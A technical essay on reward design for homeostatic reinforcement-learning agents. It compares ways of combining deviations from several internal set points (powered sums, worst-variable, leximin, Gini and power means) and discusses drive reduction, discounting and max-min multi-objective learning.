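The sum of squares reproduces the effect of deprivation, since a unit of water gives the thirstier agent five times as much reward. It has no cross-inhibition, because that agent's reward stays at 5 however hungry it is. The Euclidean distance has cross-inhibition, but it shows no effect of deprivation while water is the only variable off target, because each unit of water then reduces the drive by the same amount. When food is also off by 4, the effect appears, and the reward for a unit of water rises from 0.12 near the set point to 0.53 at three units of thirst. Of the four drives, only the root of fourth powers shows both effects throughout.

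A model of animal behaviour needs both effects if the evidence for cross-inhibition holds up. An engineered agent that only has to keep its variables near their set points may not need cross-inhibition, because cross-inhibition does not change which of two available needs the agent serves first. It matters more if the agent also weighs its needs against something outside the drive, such as effort or another task. With a root above one, for example, severe hunger gives the agent less reason to work for water.

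Mathematical convenience can also determine the choice of drive. The dynamic programming method in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* handles any of these drives when the run has a fixed length. When the run never ends and the agent discounts the future, the method's guarantee covers only q = 1 (n = m), which includes the Euclidean distance but not the sum of squares. The guarantee also covers a version that penalizes shortage but not excess, with a fixed weight for each variable, though fixed weights bring back the constant exchange rate of the plain sum.

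The four findings restrict the exponents to a range, not a single pair. A reviewer of the 2014 article objected that n and m are arbitrary, which weakens the claim that the theory describes optimal behaviour. Another suspected that the results came from fine-tuning. Keramati and Gutkin replied that the values differ between simulations because the data come from different species, and that the essential patterns hold over a wide range of values. They had also set the values to match the first part of each experiment and used them to predict the rest.

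Their simulations give some support to the claim about the range, at least for a single variable. An agent with no initial knowledge started 30 units from its set point and could move its one internal variable up or down by one unit at a time. It never strayed more than 40 units from the set point in a million trials. Deviations also stayed within bounds in a version that started at the set point with both exponents equal to 1.

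Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022) later modelled water and sodium together in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, noting that earlier studies had looked at one variable at a time. Their simulated mice could drink water, drink saltwater or do nothing. Those short of sodium took mostly saltwater, those short of water drank mostly water and some saltwater, and those at both set points drank little of either, much as real mice do. Uchida and colleagues took the exponents n and m from the 2014 article and did not test other values. A sum of squares would probably also lead each group to drink what it lacked, so the match is little evidence for those particular exponents.

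### How deep a sacrifice can go

The power n matters most when many small deviations compete with one large one. Suppose that in one state N variables are each off by a, and in another state a single variable is off by b while the rest are on target. The sums inside the root are N·aⁿ and bⁿ, so the agent prefers to sacrifice the single variable as long as

b < a · N^(1/n)

The root m drops out again because it applies to both sides. The table gives this sacrifice limit as a multiple of a. The limit is the largest deviation the agent will accept in one variable as long as the summed measure over all N variables does not increase.

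 Below the limit, the agent would rather have one variable far off target than all N variables off by a.

| Number of variables | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

With 16 variables, an agent that adds plain deviations will let one variable deviate by up to 16a, with the others at their setpoints, rather than let all 16 deviate by a. Squaring the deviations lowers this limit to 4a, and raising them to the fourth power lowers it to 2a. As the exponent n grows without bound, the limit approaches a, and the agent behaves as if only the largest deviation counted.

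The formula also gives the number of small deviations needed to equal a large one. If one need is four times as far off target as each of the others, its powered deviation equals the sum of 4 of theirs when n = 1, 16 when n = 2 and 256 when n = 4. For any finite power, enough small deviations outweigh a large one. Averaging the powered deviations instead of adding them makes no difference, since it divides both totals by the same amount.

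The sacrifice can lower the total even if the other needs recover only partly. Suppose 16 variables are each off by 2, and the agent can reduce fifteen of those deviations to 1. With a sum of squares, the total still falls if the last deviation grows to almost 7. With fourth powers, the total falls only if the last deviation stays below about 3.94.

Squaring the deviations usually protects each need well enough when an agent has only a few. In the enclosure with food, water and a lamp, if all three variables are off by one tolerance, the agent will let one of them drift to at most 1.7 tolerances to correct the other two. Fourth powers would lower this limit only to 1.3.

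Squaring deviations protects a single need less well when the agent regulates dozens of variables, and the number of variables depends partly on how the designer divides up the agent's needs. If an agent tracks food through stomach contents, blood sugar and fat reserves, one shortage can appear three times in the sum. Three food readings that are each off by *a* then add as much to the sum as one water reading off by about 1.7*a*. The designer can correct for this by giving each food reading a third of the weight.

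The limit is also relative to a, so it rises as the other needs get worse and takes no account of where lasting harm begins. Suppose a deviation of 6 is fatal and 16 variables are each off by 2. With squares, the agent would accept a deviation of up to 8 in one variable, which would kill it. With cubes the limit is 5.04. In general the limit stays below a fatal deviation L if

n > log N / log(L/a)

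which is about 2.5 here. The required power grows without bound as a approaches L, so a designer still needs a separate penalty for crossing a fatal boundary.

Without a root, high powers make rewards vary so widely in size that learning becomes difficult. At n = 8, a deviation of 0.5 adds only 0.004 to the sum, while a deviation of 4 adds 65,536. Taking the m-th root can compress the rewards without changing the sacrifice limit. With n = 8 and m = 4, a single variable off target produces a drive equal to its squared deviation, but the agent will still push a variable no further than 1.4a off target to correct 16 others that are each off by a. A designer can therefore choose n to set how much sacrifice the agent may accept, then choose m to set the size of its rewards.

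## From a combined drive to a reward over time

The exponents determine how bad a single moment is, but an agent often has to accept a worse moment now for better ones later. A designer can turn the drive into a reward by penalising the agent for its whole drive at every step, or by using the drive-reduction reward, which rewards each fall in the drive and penalises each rise. An agent that stays equally thirsty is penalised at every step under the first scheme but not under the second. Still, the two schemes favour the same behaviour as long as the agent discounts the future and its life does not end.

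### Why the two schemes agree

Let d₀ be the drive at the start, d₁ the drive after the first step, and so on. The drive-reduction reward for the first step is d₀ − d₁, and the discounted total is

(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + …

Every drive after d₀ appears twice. The first bracket contains −d₁ and the second contributes +γd₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)d₁. In the same way, d₂ leaves −γ(1 − γ)d₂. Collecting the terms gives

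total = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The agent cannot change d₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the policy that earns the most reward has the smallest discounted sum of later drives. The weights on the later drives add up to 1, so the total reward is the starting drive minus a weighted average of all later drives, in which earlier ones count for more.

The table shows an agent that is 3 units short of water, has a squared drive and can drink one unit per step, with γ = 0.9.

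| Course | Drive at each step | Total reward, undiscounted | Total reward, discounted | Discounted sum of later drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks at once | 9, 4, 1, 0 | 9 | 8.51 | 4.9 |
| Waits one step | 9, 9, 4, 1, 0 | 9 | 7.66 | 13.4 |
| Gets thirstier first | 9, 16, 9, 4, 1, 0 | 9 | 6.19 | 28.1 |

The derivation requires only that each state have a single drive value, so it holds for a sum of squares, the deviation of the worst variable, or any other aggregation rule that produces one. Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only paths that end at the set point, which few paths do in the enclosure with food, water and a lamp. The result also holds for other paths if the drive stays bounded, because discounting then shrinks the distant terms toward zero.

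### What drive reduction adds

If both schemes favour the same behaviour, the reason to prefer drive reduction is that it makes learning easier. The reward for going from a drive of d to a drive of d′ splits into two parts:

d − d′ = (d − γd′) − (1 − γ)d′

The second part is a penalty on the whole drive, multiplied by 1 − γ. The first part adds up to d₀ over time whatever the agent does, so it cannot change which policy is best, but it gives the agent immediate feedback on whether a step helped. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential-based shaping, and Yoshida and colleagues note the connection in their 2025 review.

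*“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) illustrates shaping with a simulated animal that finds a morsel of food on 30% of trials and benefits from digesting it several steps later. The animal learns the value of its starting state slowly from digestion alone and much faster when taste provides an immediate signal. A poor taste signal distorts the estimates only temporarily.

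Keramati and Gutkin also base reward on taste instead of digestion. The animal in their model estimates from a food's taste how much the food will lower its drive, and receives that estimate as its reward. They point out that seeking reward then regulates the body properly only if the estimates are right on average. Saccharine breaks this condition because its taste suggests energy it does not contain.

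Drive reduction has some experimental support. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) used a simulated body with continuous motor control to compare the homeostatic rewards of earlier studies, and those that used the difference in drive performed best.

The equivalence covers only the drive. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to two kinds of food. Its reward was 100 times the fall in the squared drive, minus small penalties for a tilted posture and for effort in the joints. In the discounted return, one unit of squared drive has a weight of 100 × (1 − γ) per step relative to these penalties, which is 1 if γ is 0.99 and 0.1 if γ is 0.999. Raising γ to make such an agent plan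 further ahead therefore also reduces the weight of its needs relative to effort, unless the multiplier rises too.

### Why the agent has to discount

Without discounting (γ = 1), every drive in the total cancels except the first and last. The total is 9 for all three courses in the table, including the one in which the agent first makes itself thirstier.

Keramati and Gutkin explain this with an hour's walk in the hills from a drop-off point to a pickup point. The walker's height stands for the drive, so going down is rewarding and going up is punishing. A walker who discounts future rewards goes down early and stays in the valley as long as possible before climbing to the pickup point. Without discounting, climbs and descents cancel, so a route over the summit earns as much reward as one through the valley. The sum of the changes in height depends only on the two end points. Keramati and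 Gutkin write this about the summed height, but that also depends on the route, since an hour in the valley adds up to less height than an hour on the summit.

The difference matters for their larger claim that animals discount because they need to keep their bodies stable. The argument works if reward is drive reduction. But an agent penalized by its full drive at every step of a fixed-length life would choose the valley without discounting. Discounting is therefore necessary for this particular reward to work, and the argument explains animal discounting only to the extent that animals compute reward this way.

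Their simulations do not show the failure that the theory allows. In the world where an agent moves a single internal variable up or down, deviations stayed bounded with γ at 0 and at 1. This is unsurprising with γ at 0, because a step towards the set point is rewarded immediately. With γ at 1, the true values of stepping towards the set point and away from it are equal. The agent probably stayed close because it began with no knowledge and was immediately punished for stepping away, before it had learned that it could recover the loss.

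Keramati and Gutkin also state that their results hold for any form of discounting, including the hyperbolic kind, in which value falls steeply at first and slowly later. This is only partly right. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 on successive rewards, the total becomes

d₀ − d₁/2 − d₂/6 − d₃/12 − …

Every deviation still lowers the agent's return, so the agent still regulates itself. But d₁ counts three times as much as d₂, whereas it would count twice as much if the same hyperbolic weights were applied directly to the drives. The policy that maximizes discounted reward can therefore differ from the one that minimizes the discounted sum of drives.

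Discounting also yields a testable prediction. Suppose an animal with a drive of 4 can choose between two sequences that both return it to 4, one by way of 1 and the other by way of 9. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 and the second −5 + 4.5 = −0.5. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals will choose the sequence that reduces the drive first.

### When the episode ends

An agent that pays its whole drive at every step can gain by dying, because death stops the payments. Drive reduction largely removes this incentive. If the run ends after T steps, the last drive has no later reward to cancel part of it, and the total is

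d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²d_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹d_T

The final term is what the infinite-horizon formula would give if the drive stayed at d_T forever. Ending the run is therefore worth exactly as much to the agent as staying in its last state indefinitely.

The agent described earlier could do no better than a steady drive of 2, so dying let it avoid a total penalty of 200. If the fatal limit is one step away, at a drive of 36, then under drive reduction living gives the agent a total reward of 0 and dying gives it 2 − 36 = −34, so it does best to live.

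An agent can still benefit from dying if its last state is better than any it could maintain alive. In the robot experiment of Yoshida and colleagues, an episode ended when either nutrient moved more than 1 unit from its set point of 0. In a world so poor that the robot could do no better than 0.8 below target in both nutrients, it would live with a drive (the squared distance from the set point) of 1.28. If it could starve of one nutrient while the other was on target, its last drive would be about 1, and the penalties for posture and effort would also stop. A designer can prevent this by setting the drive at death above any value a living agent can experience. In this experiment, any value above 2 would do, because the drive reaches its maximum of 2 at the corners of the permitted square.

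The robot's episodes also ended after 60,000 steps, and a learning program that treats this time limit like a death gives the last state far too much weight. With γ = 0.99, that state counts as much as 100 ordinary steps would at the same point. An agent that knew when the limit was due would have a reason to time its meals for it. Programs usually avoid this by adding an estimate of future reward when an episode reaches the time limit, and nothing when it ends in death.

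### Severity against duration

The root m does not affect which of two states has the lower drive, but it does affect the choice between two stretches of time. Suppose an agent must either be 6 units short of water for one day or 3 units short for three days. Leaving discounting aside, the totals are:

| Drive | 6 units off for one day | 3 units off for three days | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared deviation (n = 2, m = 1) | 36 | 27 | Three mild days |
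| Absolute deviation (n = 2, m = 2) | 6 | 9 | One severe day |

The choice flips because, for a single variable, the drive is the deviation raised to the power n/m. This ratio determines how much a deviation's severity counts relative to its duration. Three days at 3 units are as bad as one day at 9 units if the ratio is 1, 5.2 units if it is 2, and 3.9 units if it is 4.

The ratio also influences whether an agent prepares for a disturbance in advance. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, which showed that they had learned to warm themselves before the injection. The simulated agent learned the same response with drive reduction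 as its reward, although warming up early moves it further from its setpoint at first.

Whether such preparation is worthwhile depends on the shape of the drive. Suppose a cue signals that temperature will fall by two tolerances for one step, and the agent can first warm itself by one tolerance. Preparing gives a deviation of 1 before the fall and 1 during it, while doing nothing gives 0 and 2. With squared deviations, the total is 2 for preparing and 4 for doing nothing. With absolute deviations, both totals are 2, and any discounting then favours doing nothing because its deviation comes later.

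With several variables, a root above 1 has the side effect of encouraging an agent to have its shortages at the same time. Suppose an agent must spend one day 3 units short of food and one day 4 units short of water. The Euclidean distances add up to 3 + 4 = 7 if these are different days, but only 5 if they are the same day. A sum of squares gives 25 either way. A designer who believes that shortages do more harm together than apart needs a root below 1, which gives up the cross-inhibition found in animals.

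### Each state, each episode or the average

So far the rule has applied to each state, and the agent has added up the results. A designer could instead add first and apply the rule to an episode's total, or to the expected total over many episodes. Suppose the food store has a set point of 60 and a tolerance of 10, the drive is the squared deviation, and no shortage is fatal. The table shows each total divided by the length of the episode.

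| Behaviour | Rule applied to each state | Rule applied to each episode's total | Rule applied to the expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store always at 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Store at 0 for half of every episode and at 120 for the other half | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Store at 0 for one whole episode and at 120 for the next | 36 | 36 | 0 |

An agent that starves in one episode and gorges in the next gets a perfect score in the last column. Applying the rule to each episode detects this agent, but not one that does both within a single episode. Only the first column separates the steady agent from both of the others. An animal's life is not divided into episodes, so applying the rule to each state is also the only option that does not depend on where an experimenter sets the boundaries.

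Even when deviations are computed state by state, the designer can still go wrong by averaging them before combining the variables. An agent in the enclosure that alternates from episode to episode between long stays at the food and long stays at the water has the same average deviations as the one that tossed a coin between them. If the deviations are treated as constant within an episode and the fourth power is applied in each state, the powers sum to 256 + 1 = 257 for alternating and 162 for the even rounds, so the rounds are better. If the designer averages first, the sum for alternating is only 78, and alternating wrongly looks better. The same error can occur in methods that apply a rule to learned action values, because those values are themselves expected totals.

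### What the agent has to observe

An agent that cannot observe its internal state may learn the wrong habit. Suppose the drive is the squared deviation, and an agent at the spring is 3 units short of water on half its visits and 3 units over on the other half. Drinking one unit gives a reward of 5 when the agent is short and −7 when it is over. An agent that observes only its position learns the average, −1, and stops drinking, while one that also observes its water store learns to drink when it is short.

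Yoshida and colleagues' robot receives its two nutrient levels as inputs, along with 27 numbers describing its posture and movement and 40 describing the food around it. Laurencon and colleagues' agents observe only how far each variable is from its set point, which is enough to compute the drive.

Adding the internal state makes learning harder. With 100 positions and two stores of 121 levels each, the enclosure has about 1.5 million combinations before temperature is included. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* describes a way to reduce this number, in which the only internal state the agent observes is its dominant drive, and it learns separate values for each drive. With three drives, that leaves 300 combinations of position and dominant drive. However, a hungry agent cannot tell whether it is also nearly out of water, so it cannot plan to drink on the way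 to food.

If the rule applies to an episode's total, the agent needs a record of what it has collected so far. For example, an agent that has to collect equal amounts of food and water over a day cannot choose its next step from its position alone. Its current stores are not enough either, because they run down as the agent uses them. If the rule applies to states, the current levels are enough, because each level already reflects past intake minus use.

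### Continuous time

In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, time passes in discrete steps, and the discount applies per action, however long the action takes. The theory also assumes that the internal state stays fixed while the agent does nothing, so the agent would only have to reach its set point once. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) object to both simplifications in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. In their version, the body keeps changing whether or not the agent acts, and the discount depends on elapsed time.

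The reward at each instant is the rate at which the drive falls. Let V be the discounted total of future reward, d the present drive and J the discounted total of future drive. Integration by parts gives

V = d + ln(γ) · J

Since γ is below 1, ln(γ) is negative, so the policy with the highest V has the lowest J. This is the earlier result in continuous form, with −ln(γ) in place of 1 − γ. These two factors are nearly equal when γ is close to 1 (0.01005 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99).

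The learning method works with J directly. On the best course of action,

−ln(γ) · J = d + (rate of change of J)

The agent trains one neural network to predict how its body and position will change under each action, and another to estimate J. It usually takes the action with the lowest predicted value of the right-hand side, and otherwise acts at random to explore. Laurencon and colleagues avoided Q-learning, the common method of learning a value for each action, because it becomes unreliable when time steps are very short.

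They tested the method in a closed two-dimensional world with several resources. After training, they mapped the estimated J across the world for an agent that had none of one resource and was on target in everything else. The estimates were lowest near the resource the agent lacked. So the second network had learned which places were good for which need, but the maps do not measure how well the agent regulated itself over time.

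The 2024 experiment by Laurencon and colleagues, in the two-resource world described earlier, comes closer to that. The agent began with little of either resource, and both levels fell to zero and below while it explored. In a run of 6,000 iterations, the first resource had begun to approach its set point, and after 8,000 the second had too. In runs of 10,000 and 14,000, both levels stayed near their targets, although about 30% of the agent's actions were still exploratory.

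These runs show that an agent can learn from the combined drive alone, without anyone telling it which need comes first. The paper has no comparison agent, so the runs do not show that drive reduction works better than another reward. The simulation also continued when a level dropped below zero, where an animal would have died, so the runs leave open whether an agent could learn this way within one life.

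## Following the worst variable

Each increase in the power n gives the largest deviation more influence. The worst-variable rule, or maximin, takes this to its end and judges a state by its largest deviation alone:

drive = max(x₁, x₂, …, x_N)

The rule is the limit of Keramati and Gutkin's drive as both exponents grow together. When m = n, the drive is never below the largest deviation, and it exceeds it by a factor of at most N^(1/n), which shrinks towards 1 as n rises. For an agent whose food is off by 3 and water by 4, the drive soon comes close to 4:

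| n = m | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 7 | 5 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 4.002 | 4 |

At the limit, only the variable furthest from its setpoint affects the reward. If water is off by 4 and food by 3, a unit of water earns a drive-reduction reward of 1 and a unit of food earns nothing. The agent will let food's deviation grow from 3 to almost 4 in return for the smallest improvement in water.

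### The case for the rule

The usual argument for following the worst variable is that needs cannot substitute for one another. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call different goods imperfect substitutes, since it is better to be a little hungry and a little thirsty than to be starving or dehydrated. But summing the deviations raised to any power above 1 also gives this ranking. The argument for using only the largest deviation is that the variable furthest off target is the most likely to kill. *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, which models choices as attempts to avoid starvation, suggests that a decision-maker with several variables would minimize the joint probability of starvation, and might give up a large amount of one variable to avoid running out of another.

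Suppose the daily risk of death from each variable is one in a million at its set point and grows tenfold with each tolerance of deviation, reaching 1% at four tolerances and 10% at five. An agent with one variable off by five tolerances and two on target has a 10% risk, while an agent with all three off by four has a risk of about 3%. The worst-variable rule correctly ranks the second state as safer. A sum of squares penalizes the first state less (25 against 48), as does a sum of fourth powers (625 against 768).

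But the rule would also leave the first state, where the largest deviation is 5, for one in which all three variables are off by 4.9, raising the risk from 10% to 22%. Risks from separate needs accumulate, so the survival argument supports summing very steep penalties better than it supports taking the maximum.

With this rule, unlike any sum, the designer does not have to correct for how finely the needs are divided. A food shortage that shows up in three equal readings counts three times in a sum but only once under this rule, which takes only the largest. The same property makes the rule convenient for measuring performance, and Grimbly and colleagues scored their foraging agents in much the same way, by the need closest to its lethal boundary.

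### What the rule overlooks

The worst-variable rule gives the deviations (5, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) the same drive of 5, so an agent would gain nothing by completely restoring two of its three needs. Planning ahead partly solves this problem. Food and water run down, so a need that is not the worst now may become the worst on a long walk, and an agent that counts future drives has a reason to eat before it sets out. Planning does not help if one need stays worst whatever the agent does, because the drive then never depends on the others.

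The rule also makes learning harder. Suppose the agent in the enclosure stands at the water with both stores 3 tolerances short and temperature on target. In one step of drinking, the agent gains five units of water and uses one, so the water deviation falls to 2.6 while the food deviation rises to 3.1. The drive goes from 3 to 3.1, a reward of −0.1. Standing still brings both deviations to 3.1 and earns the same reward. The agent therefore has to learn from later rewards that drinking was better. With a sum of squares, drinking earns 1.63 and standing still earns −1.22.

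Errors of scale also do more harm under the worst-variable rule than under other rules. Suppose food is 30 units short and water 25 units short, with a tolerance of 10 for each, so the deviations are 3 and 2.5. If the designer mistakenly set the tolerance for water at 8, its deviation would be 3.1. With squared deviations, this error raises the value of a unit of water from 0.8 to 1.3 times that of a unit of food. With the worst-variable rule, it shifts all the value from food to water. A noisy sensor causes a similar problem, because the variable with the largest measurement errors will often appear to be the worst one.

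### Breaking ties with leximin

Leximin distinguishes (5, 5, 5) from (5, 0, 0), which are equal when compared only by their largest deviation. It compares two states by their largest deviations, then by their second largest if those are equal, and so on. The literature usually defines leximin for utilities, where more is better. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) describes an optimum that maximizes the smallest expected utility, then the second smallest while keeping the smallest at its maximum, and so on. *Leximin Approximation* (2023) lists "max-min fairness" among leximin's other names.

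Leximin never settles on a dominated state, whereas the worst-variable rule can settle on (5, 5, 5) when (5, 0, 0) is available. *The Price of Opportunity Fairness in Matroid Allocation Problems* (2024), a study of how to divide opportunities among groups, relies on a stronger result. If the set of attainable outcomes is closed, bounded and convex (any mixture of two attainable outcomes is also attainable), the leximin optimum is unique and Pareto optimal.

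Leximin is still an extreme rule, because it considers the second-worst variable only when two options have exactly equal worst values. Like the plain rule, it prefers deviations of (4.9, 4.9, 4.9) to (5, 0, 0). With continuous readings, exact ties are rare unless one variable is stuck.

When deviations vary continuously, no real-valued function can represent the leximin order, so there is no leximin drive and no drive-reduction reward. For any two given states, however, summing the deviations after raising each to the power n ranks the states as leximin does once n is large enough, and on a finite grid of values one n works for every pair. If an agent measures three deviations in steps of 0.5 up to 10, a power of 22 reproduces the leximin order exactly, but the size of the resulting reward varies by many orders of magnitude.

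A milder fix sorts the deviations in the same way, then adds them with weights that decrease from the largest deviation to the smallest. Economists devised this measure, the generalized Gini welfare function, to measure income inequality, and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to aggregate objectives. Putting all the weight on the worst variable gives the worst-variable rule, and equal weights give the average. The table compares the rules on five states, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the last column. Lower numbers are better, and the leximin column gives ranks.

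| Deviations | Sum of squares | Worst variable | Leximin rank | Gini weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | 48 | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 25 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| (5, 2, 2) | 33 | 5 | 3 | 3.8 |
| (5, 3, 0) | 34 | 5 | 4 | 3.9 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 75 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The Gini weights give every need a positive weight, with the worst-met need weighted at most six times as heavily as the best-met one. Unlike leximin, this measure is a single number, so it can serve as a drive.

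### Learning a max-min policy

An agent that applies the worst-variable rule to each state needs no special algorithm. The drive is one number, the reward is its reduction, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. Most work in multi-objective reinforcement learning poses a different problem, in which the rule applies to the expected totals. If J_k is the expected discounted total reward for objective k, the agent seeks the policy with the highest value of

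min(J₁, J₂, …, J_K)

An ordinary learner cannot directly maximize the smallest of the objectives' total rewards because it adds up rewards one step at a time, and adding up the smallest reward from each step can give a different result. If the rewards for two objectives are (3, 0) at one step and (0, 3) at the next, the smaller reward is 0 at each step, but each objective's total is 3.

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by turning the minimum into a choice of weights. If two totals are 8 and 2, equal weights give an average of 5, and putting all the weight on the second gives 2, the lowest average any weights can give. The minimum is therefore the weighted average when an opponent picks the worst weights for the agent. The problem becomes a game in which the agent picks a policy and the opponent picks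 weights that add up to 1.

The order of play does not affect the value of this game, so the opponent can move first. Once the weights are fixed, the agent has a single weighted reward to maximize and can learn with ordinary reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues also prove that the agent's best achievable score is a convex function of the weights, so repeatedly moving the weights in whatever direction lowers that score will approach the opponent's best choice without getting stuck.

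Their algorithm alternates between the two players:

1. Train a neural network to estimate the value of each action under the current weights.
2. Make a number of copies of the network, each with slightly different weights, and train each copy for one step on the same stored experience.
3. Fit a straight-line relationship between the copies' weights and their estimated scores, which shows how the score changes with each weight.
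4. Shift the weights in the direction that lowers the score, discard the copies and return to the first step.

The weights move towards whichever objectives the agent serves badly, and the agent then has more reason to serve them.

Knowing the right weights is not enough to find the right policy. Park and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking the first or second action leaves one objective at zero, and always taking the third gives each objective 1 per step. Choosing between the first two with equal probability gives each objective an average of 1.5. The opponent's best weights are one half each, which give the first two actions a score of 1.5 and the third a score of 1. An agent that simply takes a highest-scoring action may then choose the first every time, leaving the second objective at zero.

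To resolve this, they add a small randomness bonus of size α, which makes the policy spread its choices over actions of similar value. In the example, the first two actions each have probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2α))). This is 0.38 when α is 1 and 0.498 when α is 0.1, so a smaller bonus brings the policy closer to a fair coin flip between them.

Whether the policy needs randomness depends on what information it uses. An agent that remembered its last action could alternate between the first two actions, and with γ = 0.99 its totals would be about 150.8 and 149.2, compared with 150 each for the coin flip. A homeostatic agent's stores provide this kind of memory. If the agent observes its internal state and judges each state by the worst deviation, at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

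Park and colleagues compared their algorithm with one that learned from the average of the objectives and with an adaptation of an earlier fairness method, which used the minimum of the objectives' estimated values in its learning updates. In the first task, a maze of four rooms, the agent collected one item of the first type near one exit and three items of the second type near another. In the second, a traffic-light controller tried to reduce waiting times on four roads, with more cars arriving from the north and south. Returns in the traffic task are negative, so the return closest to zero is best.

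| What the agent learned from | First type (of 1) | Second type (of 3) | Worst road's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.96 | 2.88 | −1455 |
| Average of the objectives | 0.76 | 2.56 | −2397 |
| Minimum of the objectives | 0.64 | 0.60 | −1837 |

The last row shows that the minimum may give a learner little signal. If all its estimates start at zero, the minimum stays at zero until the agent has collected both types of item, which seldom happens early in training. Until then, the agent learns nothing from finding only one type. This problem affects homeostatic agents less, since at least one deviation is usually above zero, but they also get no signal about any need except the worst.

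The maze tests learning more than trade-offs, because the agent can come close to collecting everything. In the traffic task, the objectives do conflict. The algorithm gave the north and south roads weights of 0.43 and 0.30, and the east and west roads 0.15 and 0.12. The standard deviation of the four returns was 175, compared with 937 for the learner that used the average. When Park and colleagues switched off the weight updates, the gap between the roads widened again. All four roads are measured in waiting time, so the task does not test the rule's sensitivity to scale.

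The measure of success also suits their method. They score each algorithm by the minimum of the expected totals, which theirs optimizes directly. The minimum-based learner instead aims to maximize the expected value of each run's minimum. An agent that has to stay alive needs this second objective, since the minimum of the expected totals would rank the coin-tossing agent of the earlier example above the agent that makes even rounds.

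### Between the average and the minimum

More recent work treats the minimum as one end of a range. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses the generalized p-mean of N positive numbers:

((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ) / N)^(1/p)

The power mean is the average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0 (defined separately) and the minimum at p = −∞. It never rises as p falls. Its inputs must be positive, and larger must be better, so a homeostatic agent could use each variable's distance from its fatal limit. If a deviation of 6 is fatal, the state (5, 0, 0) leaves distances of 1, 6 and 6, and the state (4, 4, 4) leaves a distance of 2 for each variable.

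| p | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations (5, 0, 0) | 4.33 | 3.30 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 1 |
| Deviations (4, 4, 4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The preference changes between p = −1 and p = −2. For any p at or below zero, the mean also falls to zero as one variable approaches its fatal limit, however good the others are. A sum of deviations does not have this property at any finite power.

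The designer still has to choose p. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* proposes computing a small portfolio of policies, at least one of which is nearly optimal for any p in the range. Shapira, Xiong and Singh summarize this line of work in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, and write that a person can then choose a policy without committing to one definition of welfare in advance. They also study how much data it takes to learn an aggregation rule from past decisions. For a homeostatic agent acting alone, either approach can help the designer before the agent starts, but the agent still needs one rule once it is running.

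Adjustable weights also make rules other than the minimum easier to compute. *Projection Optimization* (2025), which trains language models on human feedback about several objectives, replaces the maximization of a weighted p-norm with a series of problems that each use a plain weighted sum. It can combine policies already trained for the separate objectives with almost no further training. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) uses the same game between weights and policy over a set of tasks, but penalizes the opponent, which sets the weights, for moving far from equal weights. Every task therefore keeps some weight. With three tasks, a largest shortfall of 2 and a penalty of ordinary strength (η = 1 in its notation), no task's weight falls below 4.5%. A similar lower limit would give a homeostatic agent some signal about every need.

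Estimation error can also make the agent underrate its worst objective, even when the estimate of each objective is unbiased. If two objectives both have a true total of 10, and the agent estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, the smaller estimate averages about 9.4. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this kind of bias for concave functions of the totals. Its method comes within ε of the best policy with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², the same rate as ordinary reinforcement learning. The minimum is concave but not smooth where two objectives tie, and guarantees of this type often require smoothness.

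### Paying people by the smaller of two tallies

Juechems and Summerfield describe an experiment that they and colleagues published in 2019, in which people's pay depended on the smaller of two quantities. Participants managed virtual zoos that started empty, with five zoos in each block and a countdown showing how long each would last. On each trial, they chose between offers of different numbers of lions and elephants. The reward was the lower of the two tallies, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units.

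The researchers recorded whether each choice added to the lower tally, which they called redressing the imbalance. The gap between the tallies and the difference between the offers both predicted these choices, with about equal weight. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain near the midline, varied with how much a choice reduced the imbalance, independently of the total number of animals. Activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex varied with the size of the imbalance.

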